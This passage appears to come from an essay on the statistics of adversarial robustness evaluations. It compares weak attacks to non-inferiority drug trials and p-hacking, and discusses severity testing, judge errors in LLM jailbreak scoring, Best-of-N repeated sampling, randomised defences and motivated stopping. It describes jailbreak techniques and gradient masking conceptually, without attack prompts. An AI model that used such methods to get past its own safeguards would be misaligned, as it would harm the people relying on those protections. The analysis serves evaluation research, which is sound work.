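A closer equivalent of a weak attack occurs in drug trials, and regulators have published guidance on it for more than 20 years. Suppose doctors already have an effective drug for a serious infection. Giving patients a placebo would be wrong, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that the new drug is not unacceptably worse. The new drug may be worth having even if it is slightly less effective, for example because it has fewer side effects.

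Before the trial, the researchers set a margin, the loss of effectiveness they want to rule out. Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass* that the usual hypotheses then change places. The null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by more than the margin, and the researchers hope to reject it.

Suppose the existing drug cures 70% of 400 patients, the new drug cures 68% of another 400, and the margin is 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from 8.4 points worse to 4.4 points better for the new drug. A loss of 10 points lies outside that range, so the new drug passes.

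The margin depends on earlier trials against a placebo. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), international guidance published by the US Food and Drug Administration, limits it to the smallest benefit over placebo that the existing drug can be relied on to have. If that drug reliably cures at least 15 percentage points more patients than a placebo, a new drug that is less than 10 points worse still beats a placebo by more than 5 points.

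All this assumes that the trial has assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Without it, a trial meant to show that a drug beats a placebo will fail to do so, but a non-inferiority trial may pass a useless drug.

Schumi and Wittes give an extreme example, in which a botched allocation gives half the patients in each group the new drug and half the old one. Suppose the old drug cures 70% of patients and the new one is useless, so only 50% of those taking it recover. About 60% of each group will recover. If the two groups have equal recovery rates, the confidence interval with 400 patients in each will run from about 7 percentage points worse to 7 points better, and the useless drug will pass.

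Ordinary faults in a drug trial can have the same effect on a smaller scale. The FDA's examples include patients not taking their medicine, and the trial enrolling patients who would have recovered anyway or who never had the disease. Staff may also be too ready to record an improvement when they know everyone is receiving a potentially active drug. These faults make a good drug and a bad one look more alike, much as a weak attack makes a vulnerable model look like a robust one.

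When a trial finds that one drug is better than another, the result also shows that the trial could detect a difference. A successful non-inferiority trial usually contains no direct evidence that it could have detected one. Similarly, an attack that breaks an image was strong enough to break it, but a failed attack provides no evidence of how strong it was.

In some illnesses, even good trials often lack assay sensitivity. The FDA's examples include depression, anxiety, angina and seasonal allergies, where trials do not reliably show that drugs known to work beat a placebo. The FDA says that without good evidence that a trial could have detected the existing drug's effect, a finding of non-inferiority is no evidence that the new drug works.

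Researchers who want to show a difference also have an incentive to run a careful trial, because most mistakes make a difference harder to see. The FDA warns that researchers who want to show the absence of a difference may have a "much weaker stimulus" to do good work. Schumi and Wittes write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless".

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also notes that poor assay sensitivity makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely, but not a false finding of superiority. Even haphazard mistakes can bias the result in this way, and the size of the bias usually can't be determined. The agency therefore wants researchers to plan in advance how they will assess a trial's sensitivity, and it warns that doubts about sensitivity may make the result impossible to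 interpret.

### Where trials and attacks differ

Carelessness can also hurt a drug company. If the company in the first example had recruited only 100 patients per group, the confidence interval would have run from 14.8 points worse to 10.8 points better, and the drug would have failed. Noisy measurements widen the interval in the same way. The FDA expects this to give companies a strong reason to measure outcomes well.

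A sloppy attack doesn't hurt a defence's author, because it makes the defence look more robust. Suppose a good attack would break 400 of 1,000 images, but a bug makes it fail on half of those. Measured robust accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The usual margin of sampling error also shrinks, from about 3.0 percentage points either way to about 2.5, so the worse evaluation looks slightly more precise. Other mistakes do hurt the author, such as letting the attack change pixels by more than the threat model allows.

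A company that believes its drug is better than the existing one has another reason to be careful. The FDA notes that such a company will want a high-quality trial, which makes it easier to rule out the margin. The designer of a robust defence has no equivalent reason, because a stronger attack might make the reported accuracy more believable but cannot raise it.

If similar earlier trials regularly showed that the existing drug was better than a placebo, a new trial with the same design can probably detect its effect too. The EMA wants companies to support this inference by comparing the patients, protocol departures and missing data with those in the earlier trials. An attack's past successes are less reassuring, because a new defence may interfere with the attack itself, for example by making the gradient useless. A new drug does not normally interfere with the instruments used to measure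 its effect, such as a thermometer.

The most direct check on a trial is to add a third group that receives a placebo. If the existing drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect an effect. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes a similar test, which plants adversarial examples for an attack to find.

The margin has no good equivalent in a search for adversarial examples. A trial need only rule out losses larger than the margin, and researchers can recruit enough patients to detect a loss of that size. But a single adversarial example, however rare or well hidden, refutes the claim that a model is robust on an image. The null hypothesis "not robust" includes both models with adversarial examples that nearly any attack would find and models with one that hardly any attack would find. An attack's miss rate on the second kind of model may be close to 100%.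 The 59 runs in the earlier calculation were enough only because it assumed that each run had a 5% chance of success, and nobody knows that chance for a real defence.

### Severe tests

Mayo, a philosopher, and Spanos, an econometrician, offer a standard that applies to both p-hacking and weak attacks. Severity is how probable it is that a test would have exposed a claim's falsity, had the claim been false. On their account, a claim passes a severe test if it meets two conditions:

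1. The data agree with the claim.
2. If the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well.

They give the example of a student who gets a very high score in a difficult exam. The score is good evidence that the student has mastered the subject, provided that students who have not mastered it would hardly ever score so high. If the exam were easy, the same score would fit the claim of mastery just as well but would be much weaker evidence for it.

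When an attack finds nothing, the result fits the claim that no permitted alteration of an image fools the model, so it meets the first condition. It meets the second only if the attack would very probably have found an adversarial example had one existed. If each run has a 5% chance of finding an existing example, one failed run gives the claim a severity of only 0.05, and 59 failed runs raise it to about 0.95.

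A p-hacked result also meets the first condition and fails the second. The p-value is below 0.05, so the data agree with the claim that an effect exists. But in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who used all four kinds of flexibility would have found a significant result 61% of the time even if there were no effect.

The best argument for grouping p-hacking with weak adversarial attacks is that, in both, a claim passes a test it would probably have passed even if it were false. The two practices don't necessarily need the same remedy, though, because a longer search makes the test of a p-hacked claim less severe and the test of a robustness claim more severe.

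Mayo adds in *Severe Testing* (2025) that sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough, because severity depends on what the test could have detected. Many of the teams whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke had sincerely tried to find flaws and still missed them.

### Calculating severity

In ordinary statistics, researchers can often calculate severity exactly. Mayo and Spanos give an example with 100 measurements and a known standard deviation of 2, which they suggest imagining as a study of lead in people's blood. The null hypothesis is that the true average is 12 or less, and the researcher will reject it if the sample average is above 12.4. The sample average is 12.3, so the researcher does not reject it. A character called Ms Rosy concludes that the true average is at most 12.1.

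If the true average were 12.1, a sample average above 12.3 would occur only 16% of the time. Ms Rosy's claim therefore has a severity of 0.16, because the test would probably have given a result this reassuring even if the true average were slightly too high. On the same data, the weaker claim that the true average is at most 13 has a severity of 0.9997. A nonsignificant result can therefore be strong evidence against a large excess but poor evidence against a small one.

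These figures come from the sampling distribution, which shows how often each possible sample average would occur for a given true average. A search for adversarial examples has no equivalent, because an attack does not draw alterations at random from a population with a known distribution, and its chance of success depends on how the defence has changed the model. Sampling alterations at random would give probabilities, but only for claims about how common adversarial examples are, and an attacker needs only one. Researchers can therefore ask whether a failed attack was a severe test, but they usually cannot quantify its severity.

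### Disputes about the measure

Statisticians and philosophers disagree about severity even where they can calculate it. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers criticised the measure in 2023, and Mayo replied in a 2025 paper. One of the critics' objections concerns an example in which researchers test whether a body of water is warmer than its normal 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The average of 100 readings is 152, with a standard error of 1, so the claim that the true average is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. The critics argue that this calculation ignores the normal temperature, because the severity would be the same if that temperature were 100 degrees.

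The three critics prefer Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two rival hypotheses. Mayo answers that the normal temperature is still part of the test, and that a reading 50 standard errors above normal would suggest a broken instrument. A reading of 152 is also far more probable if the true average is 153 than if it is 100, so comparing only those two hypotheses would make 153 look very well supported. But a true average of 153 would produce a reading above 152 about 84% of the time, so Mayo argues that the better of two hypotheses can still be very poorly tested.

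This reply applies to defence papers too. Suppose an attack breaks every image on an ordinary model but only 40% on a defended one. The defended model resists this attack much better, but the result does not rule out a stronger attack that would break the other 60%.

In a more recent criticism, *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* (2026), the philosopher Clark Glymour shows that severity does not settle at a fixed value as the sample grows. The power to detect a given effect approaches 1 with more data because the researcher compares the result with a fixed cut-off, whereas severity uses the observed result as the cut-off, which changes with the data. If the true average is exactly 12.1, the severity of the claim that it is at most 12.1 is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whether the researcher has 100 measurements or a million. Glymour concludes that researchers would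 have to demand ever higher severity as samples grow, and proves that no single schedule for raising the requirement works equally well for every possible true value.

The proof is sound, but it applies when the true value lies exactly on the boundary of the claim. Ordinary significance tests behave the same way. When the null hypothesis is exactly true, a test run without p-hacking at the 0.05 level gives a false positive 5% of the time at any sample size. But if the true average were 12.2, more data would push the severity of the claim "the average is at most 12.1" towards zero, as it should.

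Glymour also disputes the common description of severity as "attained power", meaning power recalculated with the observed result as the cut-off. For significant results, severity is one minus attained power. Mayo and Spanos said this in 2006 and used the term only to introduce their measure, so the disagreement is mostly about wording.

Neither dispute removes the requirement that a test should be likely to expose a false claim. A call for papers on Mayo's blog, Error Statistics, calls this idea widely shared but says that the problem of how to understand or satisfy it "remains unsolved". Some machine learning researchers have begun to build tests around it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a way to check whether an algorithm predicts what its designers intended. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis that must survive attempts to refute it,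 and they design their test so that an algorithm that doesn't predict what was intended will very probably fail.

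## Cases in which more search does mislead

Running another attack brings measured robust accuracy closer to the truth only if the attack stays within the threat model and somebody judges its success correctly. The case for more search also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and that the defence stays fixed while the attacks vary. When one of these conditions fails, a longer search can make the estimate less accurate.

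### Mistakes in judging success

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model's answer differs from the correct label, which a program can check. Attacks on language models are harder to score. Many are jailbreaks, which try to make a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse, so scoring one means reading the response and deciding whether it is harmful. Attacks produce far too many responses for people to read, so researchers usually give the job to another language model, called a judge.

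Suppose a judge wrongly reports success in 2% of attempts, and its mistakes are independent. If a model refuses the same request 100 times, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The formula is the same as for p-hacking, and in this case the hits are also flukes. The researcher will probably count the model as broken on this request even though it is robust. Measured robust accuracy can then fall below the true value, so it is no longer an upper bound.

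A judge's false positives favour people who design attacks. A paper introducing a new attack needs a high success rate, and with a fallible judge, extra attempts will raise the rate even if the attack is useless. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, warn that attacks with many attempts benefit from the judge's false positives on every query. An attack that tests a single, carefully prepared prompt once has only one chance of a false success.

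*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attacks on four language models and used 6,642 human labels to check responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. One attack, Best-of-N, makes random changes to the characters of a request and retries up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge. But when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people also considered harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest rate.

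That correction is severe because it assumes each success rests on a single flagged response. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports a human check of 400 flagged responses, in which repeated sampling was often less affected by false positives than a single attempt. Most runs contained several responses flagged as harmful, so at least one was likely to be truly harmful. If half of all flagged responses are truly harmful, a single one is weak evidence of a jailbreak, but five independent ones would include a real success 97% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* itself recommends collecting several flagged responses instead of stopping at the first.

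Judge errors mislead most when the model is robust, just as p-hacking produces false positives when there is no real effect. If a model complies with one attempt in ten, 100 attempts will almost certainly include a real success, and the judge's mistakes will not change the conclusion that the model is vulnerable.

A judge's mistakes are also unlikely to be fully independent. If it misclassifies one response, it may misclassify every response in the same style, so five flagged responses may be little more evidence than one. Adding judges may not help either, because judges in the audit sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Four judges did only slightly better than chance on a set of responses divided equally between harmful and harmless. However, the set contained only responses that another judge had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals that are easiest to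 classify, so the same judges would probably do better on everything an attack produces.

The problem also occurs outside security. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. If some faulty programs can pass the tests, more attempts cannot make a passing program more likely to be correct. The best number of attempts was often below ten, because beyond that the harm from accepting faulty programs outweighed the benefit of finding more correct ones.

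### Judges that treat models differently

A judge can also make equally vulnerable models look different. If α is the true success rate of an attack, the rate a judge will report on average is

(share of real successes it recognises) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attack succeeds half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60% if the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first model, but recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. Equal overall judge accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

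Something similar happened in a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Beyer and colleagues re-analysed. On 313 harmful requests, automated judging put their robustness at about 87.5% and 78.9%, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). When people judged the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge had underestimated both models' robustness, but Claude's by much more.

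Anyone can expose a false jailbreak by rereading the response, whereas exposing a p-hacker's fluke requires new data. Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers introducing an attack or defence check a sample by hand, for example 100 responses. Human readers also make mistakes, and they may disagree about what counts as harmful. Even accurate reading can't make a success rate meaningful if the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from a large study of jailbreaks. Answering would have clearly broken the relevant company policy in only one case, while seven requests were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

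### Attacks that exceed the threat model

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from many layers of a neural network. The defence kept an accuracy of about 62% on small photographs in 10 categories and 48% on photographs in 100 categories against a standard set of attacks, which could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

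Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, designed an adaptive attack and at first reported accuracies of 4% and 1%. The attack ran in rounds, each starting from the previous round's altered image. The code limited the change in each round to 8, but measured it from the image at the start of that round instead of from the original image.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and found that the total change to the picture was 8 after one round, about 15.8 after two, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. The default 20 rounds could take it to 160. A search like this is bound to succeed eventually, because enough rounds can add so much noise that no classifier could recognise the picture. More rounds produced more "successes", but these were not evidence about robustness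 within the limit.

Fort reported the bug in December 2024, and the attack's designers acknowledged it within days. With the bug corrected, the defence's accuracy was 11% on the 10-category photographs and 14% on the 100-category ones. The bug had exaggerated the attack's success by 7 and 13 percentage points respectively, whereas the original evaluation had overstated robustness by at least 51 and 34. Fort's own attacks left a stronger version of the defence with more than 20% accuracy on the 100 categories. He calls that figure preliminary, and like any result from an attack, it is an upper bound on the defence's robustness.

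Comparing each altered image with the original would have caught the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now advise saving the adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program, so that a bug in the attack cannot also corrupt the check.

An attack can also obey the limit and still produce a doubtful success. Fort showed a lecture audience two altered photographs that had fooled a version of the defence. The changes were within the limit of 8, but the audience, choosing from a short list of categories, mostly labelled a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, as the model had. If people now see a road, it is hard to call the model's answer a mistake. Two photographs and a short list of options can't show how common this is, but they show that a numerical limit may not capture what researchers mean by an adversarial example.

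Attacks on language models can break the rules less visibly. These models read text as tokens, which are numbered chunks of a few characters. Some attacks search directly for a harmful sequence of tokens and may find one that no user could produce by typing. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used attack programs often fail to filter out such sequences. In their test on one model, stricter filtering lowered the success rate only from 78% to 77%, so an invalid attack need not distort the result much. Other bugs weaken an attack: against another model, mishandling an invisible space character cut the success rate from 91% to 63%.

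### Repeated attempts against a randomised defence

Some defences make random choices, such as adding noise to an image before classifying it, so the same input can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Suppose a defence fails independently on 1% of queries. An attacker who submits the same image 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one wrong answer.

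Every wrong answer here is real, and no judge has made a mistake. But the robust accuracy of a randomised defence is undefined unless the threat model specifies the number of attempts. If it allows 100 attempts and the attacker needs only one success, 63% is the correct success rate. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter might be in that position. If it allows one attempt, the attacker succeeds 1% of the time, and reporting 63% would be misleading.

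A defence that makes random choices can fail because an attacker repeats the same attempt until it succeeds. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a defence classifies an image correctly with probability *p*, it survives *N* independent attempts with probability *p*^*N*. Making the random choices once and reusing them gives a deterministic defence with the same average accuracy on a single attempt, but an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image to it again.

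The researchers tested randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and used the results to calculate how often repeated attempts would succeed. As the number of attempts grew, the randomised version became less robust than its deterministic counterpart, even when each vote used 100 copies, as in the original defence. Using more copies per vote makes the answers more consistent but does not remove the weakness.

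Randomness can also hide adversarial examples from an evaluator. Lucas and colleagues attacked DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then cleans it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise each time and 67% with fixed noise. Both figures are upper bounds, so the fresh noise might really protect the model, or it might only have kept the attack from finding adversarial examples that exist. Carlini and colleagues suggest switching the randomness off to check whether the attack works at all. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty. Once it works, researchers can restore the randomness and look for alterations that succeed across many random choices.

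Even attacks built for randomised defences can be too weak. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, has a version for such defences, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that this version sometimes did worse than the ordinary one against defences like DiffPure. The study's attack calculated the exact gradient, which some earlier work had only approximated, and averaged it over ten sets of random choices. Against this attack, DiffPure and a similar defence were less robust than their designers had reported.

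### Comparing different numbers of attempts

Ordinary language models also choose their words partly at random, so the number of attempts matters for them too. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the rates measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). Judge errors violate measurement validity. Comparing rates based on different numbers of attempts violates conceptual coherence, as would comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

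The main example is a paper that compared two jailbreaks on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The designers of the 89% attack used it to generate 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, but they generated only one response per request with the other attack. If each attempt has just a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts will succeed. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which attack is better.

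Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with different settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. At most of these settings, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the model became more random. With more randomness, some requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance on each attempt.

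The success rate over many attempts cannot be predicted from the average rate for one attempt. Suppose that average is 1%. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, only 1% of requests will succeed even after 100 attempts at each. If every request has a 1% chance on each attempt, about 63% will succeed at least once in 100 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for differences between requests by giving each its own success probability, and uses a small number of attempts per request to estimate the success rate for a much larger number.

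Repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted 160 unaltered requests to a small version of Meta's Llama 2 model, 50 times each with sampling set to be very random, and got at least one success for 83% of them. An earlier study tried 17 published jailbreaks with about as many attempts, and the best reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who claims a new jailbreak works should at least show that it beats plain repetition.

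A defence's author can exploit the same ambiguity by comparing their defence's result after one attempt per request with a rival's result after 100. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate, and reporting tests with one attempt separately from tests with many.

### Choosing the luckiest defence

Researchers search among defences as well as attacks. Suppose a team builds 20 variants of a defence that would each classify 50% of all possible test images correctly under a certain attack. On a sample of 1,000 images, each variant's measured accuracy will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 53%. The team can publish that variant as an improvement, although it is no better than the others.

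This is p-hacking in nearly its original form, because trying more variants creates the error. Its size depends on the number of test images:

| Test images | Typical error of one variant | Expected accuracy of the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 points | 65% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 59% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 51% |

In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because similar variants tested on the same images tend to do well or badly together. But the inflation can matter for language models, where test sets are often small. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations with as few as 40 harmful requests, and calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 58%.

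Attacks can also benefit from this kind of luck. If researchers try many standard prompts on a set of requests and report only the highest success rate, that rate tends to rise with the number of prompts. Testing the chosen prompt on new requests removes the advantage, just as testing the chosen defence on new images would bring its accuracy back to about 50% on average.

Luck can explain a difference of a few percentage points, but not the drop in accuracy of "Ensemble everything everywhere" from 62% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 images, which leaves more room for luck than most evaluations do. Even so, if a team had tested 20 variants with a true accuracy of 11%, the luckiest would have scored only about 17%.

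### Tuning a defence to one attack

A larger gap between measured and true robust accuracy can arise when a designer keeps changing a defence until a particular attack fails. Suppose each of 20 variants has a true robust accuracy of 10%. The attack finds nearly all the adversarial examples for 19 of them, but the last variant makes the gradient useless to the attack, so its measured accuracy is 60%. A designer who picks the variant with the highest measured accuracy will pick the one whose faults the attack is worst at finding.

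Uesato and colleagues warn that a designer who optimises accuracy under one fixed attack may hide adversarial examples from that attack without removing them. In the example, the extra 50 points would remain on a million new images, because the attack would fail on them for the same reason.

Testing on new images can therefore expose a variant that scored well by luck, but only a different attack can expose one that a designer tuned to the old attack. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a language model trained to resist an attack that searches for text likely to make the model begin its answer with a particular agreeable phrase. The training also worked fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same phrase. But R2D2 remained vulnerable to an attack that depends much less on that phrase, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

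## When the search for attacks stops

Researchers can always try one more attack on a defence, so they have to decide when to stop. A psychologist collecting data faces the same decision. In both fields, the timing can favour the result the researcher wants, but stopping is risky at different moments.

### Stopping after a success or a failure

In optional stopping, a psychologist stops collecting data once the result is significant, and that result may be a fluke. Someone attacking a defence can safely stop after a success, because running the model on the altered image confirms it. Searching until something breaks is also harmless, since no amount of searching will break a robust model. But stopping is harmless only for the image just broken. A researcher who stops after breaking one image out of 1,000 will measure a robust accuracy of 99.9%, even if many of the other images could also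 be broken.

An author who stops while the attacks are still failing can undermine a defence's evaluation, because the author can publish those failures as evidence of robustness. A psychologist who stops too early may miss a real effect, but seldom wants a null result.

### Motivated stopping and motivated continuation

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people hold unwelcome conclusions to a higher standard than welcome ones. They ask whether the evidence forces them to believe an unwelcome claim, but only whether it allows them to believe a welcome one.

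A similar bias can affect how long people look for evidence. They may end a search early because they like the current result, which is called motivated stopping, or prolong it because they don't, which is called motivated continuation. R. A. Fisher, who did much to create modern significance testing, insisted in the 1950s that nobody had yet shown that smoking causes lung cancer. He smoked and consulted for tobacco firms, which may have made more research seem necessary to him.

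P-hackers collect more data after a disappointing analysis and stop at the first significant one. A defence's author can also keep looking after an unwelcome result and stop after a welcome one. If an attack breaks the model, the author may suspect a bug and go through the code, but a failed attack gives the author less reason to look. An author who checks only after successful attacks will miss bugs that make an attack too weak. People who design attacks can have the opposite blind spot and miss bugs that make an attack look too strong. The bug that exaggerated the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" came to light when Fort, one of the defence's designers, reran the code.

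*Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019) tested whether people stop gathering evidence sooner when they like the answer, even if they earn more by being right. Players in an online game watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged which kind of factory they were in. Each item had a 60% chance of being a television in a television factory and a 40% chance in a telephone factory. The two kinds of factory were equally likely. Players could watch as long as they wanted, and they gained points for a correct answer and lost points for a wrong one.

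Each player had also "invested" in one kind of factory. They gained points when they were in that kind and lost points when they were in the other, whatever they answered. Wishful thinking could therefore only lose them points.

The researchers recruited 100 people to play 80 rounds each. They excluded ten who usually answered before seeing a second item, three whose answers were little better than guesses and three who were probably bots. In 53.7% of rounds, the remaining 84 said they were in the factory they had invested in, significantly more often than they really were. They gave that answer after seeing fewer items and on weaker evidence. They were wrong in 31% of the rounds when they were in the other factory, compared with 25% when they were in the one they had invested in. A second study with 92 people found the same pattern.

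To explain the bias, Gesiarz and colleagues fitted a model in which each player keeps a running total of the evidence and answers when it reaches one of two thresholds. In the version that fitted best, the total started slightly closer to the threshold for the welcome answer and moved faster when players were in the welcome factory. A head start alone would matter less as evidence accumulated, but giving welcome evidence more weight is harder to correct because the bias can grow as people see more.

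The effect was fairly small, and a factory game is very different from a security evaluation. Players could choose only when to stop, whereas a researcher also chooses what to try. But the game separates the evidence from the player's reaction to it. Each television multiplies the odds of a television factory by 1.5, and each telephone divides them by 1.5. If a player stops after seeing two more televisions than telephones, the probability of a television factory is 69%. Anyone with a list of the items can calculate this without knowing which factory the player had invested in or why the player stopped.

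### What a failed search shows

The same kind of calculation works for a search that finds no attack. Here, a defence counts as breakable if some attack within the threat model would greatly reduce its reported accuracy. This example assumes that an untested defence has a 0.9 probability of being breakable. The exact figure is a guess, but a high one is reasonable. Athalye's group broke seven of the nine defences within its scope, and *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty published defences that later research showed to be ineffective.

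Now divide the search into equal units of effort, such as a day's work. If the defence is breakable, each unit has a probability *h* of finding the break, whatever happened in the earlier units. If it is not, every unit fails. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the defence is breakable after *n* failed units is

0.9 × (1 − *h*)^*n* / [0.9 × (1 − *h*)^*n* + 0.1].

The table compares an attack that suits the defence fairly well with one that is ten times less likely to succeed per unit.

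| Failed units | Probability of being breakable, *h* = 0.05 | Probability of being breakable, *h* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 84% | 90% |
| 50 | 41% | 88% |
| 100 | 5% | 85% |
| 500 | below 0.1% | 42% |

The defence becomes more likely to be robust than breakable after 43 failed units of the better attack, or 439 of the worse one. Each failed unit of the worse attack is therefore about a tenth as informative.

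The starting probability matters too. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the chance that the defence is breakable after 50 failed units of the better attack would be only 7% instead of 41%.

In practice nobody knows *h*, which makes failures less reassuring than the table implies. Suppose a researcher thinks that, if the defence is breakable, *h* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.005. After 100 failures, the probability that the defence is breakable is 73%, not the 36% given by using the average of the two values, 0.0275. A long run of failures is evidence both that the defence is robust and that the attack is poorly suited to it. If the defence is breakable despite the 100 failures, there is a 99% chance that *h* is 0.005.

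### Whether the reason for stopping matters

Suppose two authors each spend 50 units attacking their own defence, with *h* = 0.05, and every unit fails. One had planned to spend 50, while the other had planned to spend 100 but stopped at 50 because they were pleased with the result. The second author stopped for a bad reason, but the probability that the defence is breakable is 41% in both cases.

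To see why, let *s* be the probability that the second author stops after seeing 50 failures. If that decision depends only on the failures, *s* is the same whether or not the defence is breakable, so it cancels:

odds that the defence is breakable = (0.9 / 0.1) × 0.95^50 × (*s* / *s*) ≈ 0.69, or a probability of 41%.

The cancellation fails if the author knows something that isn't in the recorded results. For example, an author might notice a weak point in the design and stop before testing it. If authors with breakable defences were twice as likely as those with robust ones to stop after 50 failures, the odds that the defence is breakable would double, and the probability would rise from 41% to 58%. *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) quotes the philosopher Katie Steele, who makes a similar point about experiments in general. She says that when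 one person runs an experiment and another interprets it, the choice of stopping rule may reveal what the experimenter believed.

An author's motive usually does harm in a simpler way, by changing how much evidence is collected. If an author is pleased with ten failed attacks and stops there, there is still an 84% chance that the defence is breakable. Searching for another 90 units would either have found a break or reduced that chance to 5%.

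Motive can also affect the choice of attack. Someone who would rather not find a break may keep running an attack that the defence was built to stop. Because *h* is so low for that attack, even a long run of failures is little evidence that the defence is robust.

Motive can also bias comparisons between defences, because authors may work harder at breaking a rival's defence than their own. Suppose every image has an adversarial example on both defences, and each unit of effort has a 5% chance of finding it. An author who spends 10 units per image on their own defence and 100 on the rival's will on average measure robust accuracies of 60% and 0.6%, although the true figure for both is zero. Readers can allow for the difference in effort only if the paper reports it. This unequal effort is much like the "baseline nerfing" that Leech and colleagues describe.

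### The frequentist objection

Many statisticians reject the idea that the reason for stopping can make no difference to the evidence. The idea rests on what Fletcher calls the stopping rule principle, which holds that the same data provide the same evidence whatever rule ended the experiment. The principle does not cover cases where the rule itself carries information, as with the author who has noticed a weak point.

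Fletcher illustrates the disagreement with a researcher who catches fruit flies to test whether white and red eyes are equally common. The researcher catches 12 flies, nine with white eyes and three with red. If the plan was to catch 12 flies, the p-value is about 0.07. If the plan was to stop at the third red-eyed fly, it is about 0.03. The same flies therefore give a significant result only under the second plan. This happens because a p-value depends on results that could have occurred but didn't, and the two plans allow different ones. Bayesian methods usually compare how probable the actual data are under each hypothesis, and that comparison is the same for both plans. Steele (2013) says in *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference* that once the result is in, other possible outcomes matter only for classical inference.

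Bayesians often object that this makes the evidence depend on the experimenter's private intentions. The Bayesian statistician I. J. Good liked to say that followers of Fisher could cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead. In the blog post *Who is allowed to cheat?*, Mayo (2013) recalls answering that frequentists would have to report the error rate of the whole procedure, whereas Bayesians are free to ignore the stopping rule, so perhaps Bayesians are the ones allowed to cheat. For Mayo, intentions are irrelevant. A researcher who samples until the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero is sure to reject the null hypothesis, so the test has no chance of showing that there is no effect.

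*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) agrees that optional stopping is cheating when researchers use p-values, but argues that nobody can fool a reader this way with a Bayes factor. This is partly because the same data often count as weaker evidence when measured by a Bayes factor. In one of the paper's examples, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 2.

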